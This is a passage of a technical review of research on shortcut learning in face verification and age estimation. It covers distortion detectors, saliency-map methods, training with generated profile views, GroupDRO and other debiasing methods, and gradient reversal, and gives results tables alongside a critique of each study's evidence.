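Here r is one value in the layer's response to the photograph, m is the average of that value over the ordinary faces, and the sum covers all values in the layer. The denominator prevents a few large values from dominating the result.

VGG-Face has 20 such layers, so each photograph gave 20 distances. The researchers trained a classifier on these distances, using 10,000 ordinary photographs and 10,000 distorted ones. The distortions were black lines, pixel noise and coverings over the forehead, eyes or lower face. They then tested the classifier on PaSC and MEDS, two databases it had not trained on. Half of the test pictures were distorted, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

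| Distortion | VGG-Face, PaSC | VGG-Face, MEDS | LightCNN, PaSC | LightCNN, MEDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beard-like covering | 99.8% | 86.8% | 89.5% | 92.2% |
| Covering over the eyes | 99.7% | 86.0% | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Covering over the forehead | 99.8% | 84.4% | 81.7% | 92.9% |
| Black lines | 99.9% | 84.4% | 89.7% | 68.4% |
| Pixel noise | 99.8% | 85.4% | 93.2% | 92.9% |

Goswami and colleagues attribute LightCNN's lower accuracy to its having fewer layers. This explanation fits the PaSC results, but on MEDS the detector did better with LightCNN for every distortion except the black lines. Most of the information may also come from very few layers. A detector that used only the most informative layer of VGG-Face averaged 95.8% on PaSC and 79.3% on MEDS.

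The detector sometimes raised a false alarm when the light was very bright or very dim. The researchers see this as a fault to correct, since nobody had distorted those photographs. But such alarms could help find ordinary features that cause errors, because unusual light may well lead to a wrong match. Testing this would require comparing the alarms with the network's errors on undistorted photographs.

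The detector recognizes unusual responses in the layers, but an unusual response need not change a decision, so high accuracy in this test does not show that the detector can find the cause of a failure. For shortcuts, the more serious problem is that the detector may miss the cause. If the lamp on the left was common in the training photographs, the layers may respond to it normally even though it causes a false accept. The detector had also trained on the same five kinds of distortion that appeared in the test, so its accuracy on other kinds is uncertain.

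### Maps of important pixels

A saliency map colours each part of a photograph according to how strongly it affects the network's output. For face verification, it can mark the areas that raise the similarity of two faces. The methods differ mainly in how they measure that effect:

- Grad-CAM takes the response of a late layer, which has a coarse grid of positions, weights it by its influence on the score and stretches the result over the photograph.
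- CorrRISE covers random parts of the faces with black patches and checks which patches coincide with a lower similarity.
- FGGB traces the individual values of the embedding back to the pixels.

In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) tested an assumption behind Grad-CAM, that each position in the late layer depends only on the pixels beneath it. They selected one position at a time and changed the photograph until the response there disappeared. In a shallow network, the pixels that had to change lay roughly under that position. In deeper networks, positions at the top of the grid depended on the centre of the face. A Grad-CAM map could therefore mark the forehead when the evidence came from the nose.

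One method, FAME, adapts a technique for attacking networks. It changes the pixels in 500 small steps to reduce the similarity of two faces, then marks the pixels that changed most. For a person with a scarf over the mouth, the map of evidence for a match mainly marked the eyes and forehead, and a second map, of evidence against a match, marked the covered area.

To compare the methods, Zhang and Günther removed pixels from one photograph, most important first, and measured how quickly verification accuracy fell. They also added pixels to an empty picture in the same order. The table shows the average accuracy during each process for pairs of a frontal and a profile face. A good map gives a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

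| Method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 85.2% |
| FGGB | 58.7% | 90.9% |
| CorrRISE | 56.3% | 96.1% |
| FAME | 55.8% | 96.2% |

FAME and CorrRISE score almost the same, although Zhang and Günther describe CorrRISE's maps as noisier and more scattered. Rather different maps can evidently score about equally well, so a good score does not prove that a map gives the right explanation. Zhang and Günther acknowledge that there is no generally accepted measure of a map's quality. They also cite earlier evidence that some saliency maps are insensitive to the network's weights, so these maps may reflect the picture more than the network.

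Removing pixels with a black patch also adds sharp edges that the network may respond to, so a change in the score can come from the patch as well as from what it hides.

*Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025) avoids part of this uncertainty by building the explanation into the network. The network compares small patches of the two faces, in one version only 28 × 28 pixels, and calculates the overall similarity from these comparisons, so the map shows the values that produced the score. When the head angle differed between two photographs of the same person, as few as 20% of the patches had their best match at the same position in the other photograph. The closest competing method needed 2,260 runs of the network to produce one map.

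*Found in Translation* (2025) divides the face into more familiar parts, such as the eyes or mouth, then covers them and measures how the similarity changes. The researchers checked the resulting maps by pasting the eyes or half of the face from one person's photograph into another's, so they knew in advance which area should look similar. The maps responded to these changes. This check is better evidence than a map that merely looks plausible, but it only tests whether the map finds the right place.

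Even a map that marks the right area may not identify the cause of a failure, because one area can contain several features. If the map marks the side of the nose, the network may be using the shape of the nose or the shadow a lamp casts there. Lighting is especially hard to locate because it affects the whole face. A map also cannot show whether the network should use what it marks. A highlighted beard could be legitimate evidence in one pair of images and cause a false accept in another.

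A map is still a useful source of hypotheses. If it marks the shaded side of the nose in many false accepts, investigators have a reason to test whether the lighting caused them. They can move the lamp while keeping the nose the same, and count how many decisions change.

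## Which changes to training or input reduce the dependence?

Once developers know which feature causes a failure, they can retrain the network or change the photographs it receives. If the training set lacks certain head angles or kinds of light, they can add photographs that include them. If the network has learned a shortcut, more photographs of the same kind will not help, and developers have to weaken the link between the feature and the answer.

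Adding artificial profile views to the training set has clearly improved recognition of faces in full profile. Most evidence on removing shortcuts comes from models that predict age or other attributes, and a study of identity recognition found only small gains.

### Adding the missing views

In *Towards Large-Scale Pose-Invariant Face Recognition Using Face Defrontalization*, Mesec and Jović (2025) generated profile images to make up for the shortage of them in public training sets. They trained an image generator on frontal and profile photographs of about 50,000 people from a private collection. The generator takes one half of a frontal face and produces an image of the same person in full profile.

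They then trained ResNet-50 with the ArcFace loss on 5.8 million photographs of about 85,000 people, once with the original photographs and once with about 20% of them turned into profile views. They compared the two networks on Multi-PIE, a set of laboratory photographs taken at known angles. The networks had to pick the right person out of 137.

| Head angle | Original photographs | With generated profiles |
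|---|---|---|
| Up to 45° | 100% | 100% |
| 60° | 99.5% | 99.83% |
| 75° | 95.64% | 97.0% |
| 90° | 70.03% | 78.6% |

At full profile, the error rate fell from 30.0% to 21.4%. It also fell by nearly a third at 75°, although the generator produced only full profiles. Mesec and Jović take this as evidence that the network generalises well.

However, 60° and 75° lie between the frontal views that real photographs cover well and the generated profiles, and networks handle angles between known ones more easily than angles beyond them. When Kortylewski and colleagues trained networks on real photographs at −45°, 0° and 45°, VGG-16 did much better than AlexNet at the angles in between. With artificial faces, though, both networks had done badly outside the trained range. The generated profiles also turn the head only sideways, so they may not help when someone looks down.

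The gains on ordinary benchmarks were small. Accuracy rose from 97.90% to 98.11% on Celebrities in Frontal-Profile, or 15 more correct pairs out of 7,000, and from 92.66% to 92.97% on Cross-Pose LFW, or 18 more out of 6,000. Mesec and Jović trained only one network each way, so differences of this size may be due to chance. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, there was only one additional error in 6,000 pairs.

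The opposite approach is to turn a profile into a frontal face before recognition. Mesec and Jović tried this with FFWM, a published model, and accuracy on Celebrities in Frontal-Profile fell from 97.9% to 85.2%. Yet FFWM's published result on Multi-PIE is 93.2% at full profile, far better than either of their networks. FFWM had trained on Multi-PIE photographs of other people, and Mesec and Jović suspect that it overfit to that dataset.

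Generated faces can also add variety without targeting a particular gap in the training data. *AugGen* (2025) reports that adding synthetic faces to a real training set improved results on all the public benchmarks it studied. These overall scores do not show whether the network became less sensitive to any one feature.

None of these experiments added relit photographs to the training set, so they don't show whether doing so would reduce a network's dependence on lighting. Developers could make such photographs with the relighting formula described earlier, but they should then test the network on light directions left out of training.

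New views of a face can help when angles are missing, a problem that penalties on large weights barely reduced. But they cannot recover details hidden in a photograph, such as a chin behind a beard.

### Giving rare cases more weight

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, and a rare group of photographs has little influence on that average. In an invented example, an age model has an average loss of 0.1 on 990 photographs of clean-faced children and 3.0 on ten photographs of children with drawn stubble. The overall average is only 0.129, even though the model does very badly on the photographs with stubble.

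Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss:

1. Developers divide the training photographs into groups by the correct answer and the misleading feature, such as "child with stubble".
2. The training program calculates the average loss of each group.
3. It increases the weights of groups with high losses relative to the others.
4. It updates the network to reduce the weighted sum of the group losses, then repeats the process from step 2.

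Weighting the two groups of children equally in the loss would raise it from 0.129 to 1.55, and nearly all of it would come from the photographs with stubble.

Small groups need further protection, because a network can memorise a few photographs without learning a better rule. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a version of GroupDRO that adds C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of photographs in the group and C is a constant that developers choose. The added term is seven times as large for a group of eight photographs as for a group of 392. GroupDRO also relies on strong weight decay and on stopping training before the network has memorised the rare photographs.

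The method requires a group label for every training and validation photograph, so developers must already know which feature is misleading. The grouping is manageable when a task has two possible answers and one such feature. In face recognition, 85,000 people and two lamp positions would produce 170,000 groups, many with few photographs or none. The next experiments therefore concern simpler tasks.

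### Retraining age models to ignore drawn marks

Sarridis and colleagues tested whether a small amount of retraining could make age models less sensitive to drawn stubble, moustaches, eye make-up and lipstick. They left the seven models unchanged and trained a small classifier on the features, or internal values, that each model computes from a photograph. The classifier learned to separate underage from older people. They call it a linear probe, though it has two layers.

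The training photographs came from the FairFace dataset. The researchers added altered photographs of underage people, amounting to 1%, 5% or 10% of the underage photographs. They compared ordinary training and GroupDRO with three other methods:

- LfF trains a deliberately biased model and uses its mistakes to find photographs that contradict the shortcut.
- FLAC reduces the information that the features share with the misleading attribute.
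- BPA sorts photographs into clusters by their features and reweights the clusters, so it needs no group labels.

The table shows the percentage of children each model still classified as underage after the most damaging of the four alterations. The original models were not trained on altered photographs and did not have a new classifier.

| Model | Original | Ordinary training, 1% altered | GroupDRO, 1% altered | BPA, 1% altered | Ordinary training, 10% altered |
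|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 88.4 | 84.7 | 93.7 | 95.6 | 90.7 |
| MiVOLO | 29.8 | 59.2 | 71.0 | 93.0 | 81.4 |
| ViT-Age | 73.0 | 80.6 | 77.3 | 92.3 | 94.3 |
| SigLIP2 | 61.6 | 87.2 | 82.7 | 93.2 | 95.4 |
| MetaCLIP2 | 64.6 | 78.0 | 86.9 | 89.2 | 88.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 87.9 | 85.8 | 92.3 | 94.0 | 92.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 97.5 | 89.2 | 92.8 | 95.4 | 97.9 |

When 1% of the photographs were altered, BPA gave the best result for every model. It reduced MiVOLO's flip rate under stubble from 34.3% after ordinary training to 3.7%. The frozen features must therefore already contain information that helps distinguish a child with drawn stubble from an older person.

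When altered photographs were more common in the training data, the choice of method mattered less. Ordinary training with 10% altered photographs did better than BPA with 1% for three of the seven models. GroupDRO was inconsistent. With 10% altered photographs, it kept 70.7% of MiVOLO's decisions correct, compared with 81.4% for ordinary training.

The experiment's main weakness is that its test set contained only children. A classifier that called everyone underage would score 100% and have a flip rate of zero. Sarridis and colleagues do not report how often the new classifiers wrongly rejected older people or how they performed on unaltered photographs, so any loss of accuracy from the remedy is unknown.

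The experiments also did not include a classifier trained without altered photographs, so some of the improvement over the original models may come from the new classifier itself, which learned this exact task on photographs from the same collection as the test. A new classifier can also reduce accuracy. LLaVA-1.6 got 97.5% right in its original form but 95.4% with BPA and 1% altered photographs.

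### When rare cases are very rare

Delzer and Bender compared correction methods under harsher conditions. For most tasks, they trained a ResNet-18 network on only 800 pictures, with eight in each rare group. Two tasks used CelebA faces, but the networks had to recognise attributes, not identity. In one, a bold watermark usually accompanied a smile, and in the other, gender usually indicated whether the person had blond hair.

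In one version of each task, the misleading feature matched the answer in 98% of the pictures. On smiles, GroupDRO raised the average of the four groups' accuracies from 51.3% to 56.3%, but accuracy in the worst group fell from 7.3% to 4.8%. On blond hair, the average rose only from 72.7% to 73.0%.

The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which raised the average to about 79% on both tasks. An image generator changes each picture just enough to reverse the network's answer. A teacher, who would normally be a human expert, then decides whether the correct answer has changed too. If the generator has only made the watermark bolder, the person is still not smiling, so CFKD adds the picture to the training set with its old label, which supplies the rare cases that the dataset lacks.

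The comparison favours CFKD in some respects. Its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which the other methods did not have. Bender also helped to develop CFKD. GroupDRO normally trains a network from scratch, but here it had to correct one that was already biased. The researchers also had little basis for choosing GroupDRO's settings, because each rare group had only two validation pictures.

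The study also tested whether a program called SpRAy could find the groups automatically. SpRAy maps the pixels that influence each decision and sorts similar maps into clusters. It could not supply the labels that GroupDRO needed. For blond hair, it often grouped the pictures by background colour instead of gender, which may point to another shortcut in the data. In the watermark task, only 20% of its labels for one rare group were correct.

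CFKD needs no group labels, but it needs a good image generator and a reliable teacher. It would be difficult to apply to identity recognition because the generator has to make a separate set of pictures for each change from one predicted person to another, and a training set with 85,000 people allows billions of such changes.

### Removing an attribute from the embedding

Gradient reversal is meant to remove information about a feature from the embedding. Developers attach a small network, called an attribute head, that learns to predict the feature from the embedding, such as whether the person is wearing a hat. Its loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 when p is 0.9, and 0.69 when p is 0.5, which is chance for a yes-or-no feature.

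At each training step, the program calculates how every weight affects this loss and changes the head's weights to improve its prediction. A reversal layer between the head and the embedding flips the sign of the correction, so the main network's weights change to make hats harder to detect. If the head became consistently wrong, the next steps would teach it to reverse its answers. The reversal layer therefore pushes the embedding towards a state in which the head can only guess.

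*The Good, the Better, and the Best* combines gradient reversal with the opposite treatment, which encourages the embedding to keep certain attributes. If θ stands for the main network's weights and η for the step size, each update is

Δθ = −η · [ ∂L_identity/∂θ + 5 · ∂L_encouraged/∂θ − 2 · ∂L_suppressed/∂θ ]

The minus sign in front of the last term comes from the reversal layer. The researchers chose the factors 5 and 2 in preliminary tests.

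They used 19 of the attribute labels in MAAD-Face, a large public collection, and sorted them into five groups:

- Eye region: bags under the eyes, bushy eyebrows, arched eyebrows, eyeglasses, no eyewear
- Mouth: big lips, lipstick
- Nose: big nose, pointy nose
- Hair: bald, wavy hair, receding hairline, fringe, sideburns, and black, blond or grey hair
- Accessories: hat, earrings

They trained a Swin Transformer on about 252,000 tightly cropped photographs and tested it on four verification benchmarks, CALFW, AgeDB, CACD-VS and ECAF. ECAF gave two results, one for pairs with an adult and a childhood photograph and one for pairs of childhood photographs. The table shows the average of the five results.

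| Encouraged | Suppressed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 84.13% |
| Eye region | None | 84.65% |
| Mouth | None | 84.39% |
| Nose | None | 84.70% |
| Hair | None | 84.52% |
| Accessories | None | 84.28% |
| Eye region, nose | None | 84.31% |
| Eye region, mouth | None | 84.59% |
| Eye region, mouth, nose | None | 84.66% |
| All five groups | None | 84.26% |
| Eye region, mouth, nose | Accessories | 84.74% |
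| Eye region, mouth, nose | Hair | 84.04% |

The best combination improved on ordinary training by 0.61 percentage points, and encouraging the network to use the nose did almost as well on its own. The researchers conclude that suppressing irrelevant attributes brings a further gain, but suppressing accessories added only 0.08 points.

Encouraging the eye region or the nose alone raised accuracy by more than half a point, but encouraging both raised it by only 0.18 points. Results may vary by a few tenths of a point between training runs, which could explain this. If so, most of the differences in the table mean little. The paper gives no margins of error. On CALFW, all 11 variants did worse than ordinary training. The clearest gains were on AgeDB, where every variant beat the original 81.97% by 0.86 to 1.6 points.

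The choice of attributes to encourage is also questionable for security. The supposedly identity-relevant groups include eyeglasses and lipstick, which anyone can change in seconds. Training the embedding to record them could make recognition depend more on them.

### Why suppressing hair made recognition worse

The researchers expected hair to matter little for identity, but suppressing it lowered average accuracy from 84.66% to 84.04%, slightly below ordinary training. About two thirds of this loss came from pairs of childhood photographs, where accuracy fell from 80.50% to 78.35%. On CALFW, accuracy rose slightly.

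To find out why, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the attribute labels alone. A classifier using only the hair labels correctly decided whether two photographs showed the same person in 79.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. With all 19 labels, it reached 85.3%. The hat and earring labels alone gave 75.1%, which is surprisingly high for things people take off every day, so part of these scores may come from how the researchers constructed the pairs.

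People's hair may change little across their photographs in common face datasets. If so, hair helps a network sort the training photographs by person and pass benchmarks in which people keep the same hairstyle. Suppressing hair information would then lower accuracy on those benchmarks, even if it made the system more reliable after a haircut. Some of the hair labels, such as baldness and a receding hairline, also describe slow changes that can legitimately help identify someone.

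The researchers propose suppression as a way to diagnose shortcuts. They say that a gain in accuracy after suppression suggests a shortcut, yet for hair they treat a loss as a sign of one. Accuracy on an ordinary benchmark cannot show whether a feature is a shortcut. A better test would check whether suppression reduces errors on genuine pairs with different hairstyles and impostor pairs with similar ones. It should also measure how well a newly trained attribute head can still detect hair in the embedding, because the paper reports only verification accuracy.

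Gradient reversal needs attribute labels for the training photographs, and someone has to decide which attributes are irrelevant. That decision can be uncertain, as the result for hair shows.

### Cropping and controlled capture

Cropping removes the background without anyone having to know which backgrounds are misleading, but it does nothing about lighting, pose or beards. The crop must also match the one used to train the network and set the threshold.

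Controlled capture, with even light and a frontal pose, addresses features that remain after cropping. NIST found lower error rates for visa photographs than for border kiosk photographs, which is consistent with a benefit, though the two tests differed in more than light and pose. Beards still cause errors under controlled conditions, as in the Hadrian test. Somebody also has to supervise the photograph, which is difficult when people take it at home on their phones.

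### Switching off sensitive filters

Goswami and colleagues tried to correct the network's response to photographs that their detector had flagged as distorted. They compared the responses of each filter, a part of the network that picks out a small pattern, to 10,000 photographs with and without distortion. They then switched off the filters whose responses changed most in the most affected layers, a technique they call selective dropout. They chose how many to switch off by measuring verification performance on the training data.

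They also smoothed each flagged photograph with a median filter, which replaces every pixel with the middle value in the 5 × 5 square around it. The table shows the percentage of genuine pairs accepted at a 1% false accept rate.

| Network and database | Unaltered | Distorted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightCNN, MEDS | 89.3% | 41.6% | 61.3% |
| LightCNN, PaSC | 60.5% | 25.9% | 36.2% |
| VGG-Face, MEDS | 78.4% | 30.5% | 40.6% |
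| VGG-Face, PaSC | 54.3% | 14.6% | 24.8% |

The correction recovered between 21% and 41% of the lost performance. The paper does not test switching off filters separately from smoothing, so it is unclear how much the filters contributed. Smoothing alone would erase most black lines that are one pixel wide. The mixture of distortions is also uncertain, because LightCNN's acceptance rates for the five distortions on MEDS average 62.4% in the paper's main results, well above the 41.6% given here.

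These 2018 results are weak evidence about ordinary features. A beard or a shadow is much too large for a 5 × 5 filter to remove, and the filters that respond to a shadow may also help to detect the shape of the nose. Since the detector sometimes flagged undistorted photographs that were very bright or dark, the correction would also alter the network's response to them. Goswami and colleagues do not report how this affects recognition accuracy.

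### When someone adapts to the remedy

Someone trying to fool a retrained system can choose a change that its developers did not anticipate, and none of these studies tested its remedy against such a person. Sarridis and colleagues used the same drawing program for the training and test photographs, and Goswami and colleagues selected the filters using the same five kinds of distortion as in the test.

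A first step would be to leave one kind of change out of training and test the model on it. For example, researchers could train an age model with drawn stubble and lipstick, then test it on realistic generated moustaches, which fooled the original models much more often than drawn moustaches did. For a network trained with generated profiles, the test should include faces that tilt as well as turn.

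Evaluators should then run a worst-case search against the retrained model. Retesting the photographs that fooled the old model is not enough, because retraining may have changed which features fool it. The search should also cover combinations of features, since GroupDRO protects only the groups that developers have labelled, and a child with both stubble and glasses may belong to none of them.
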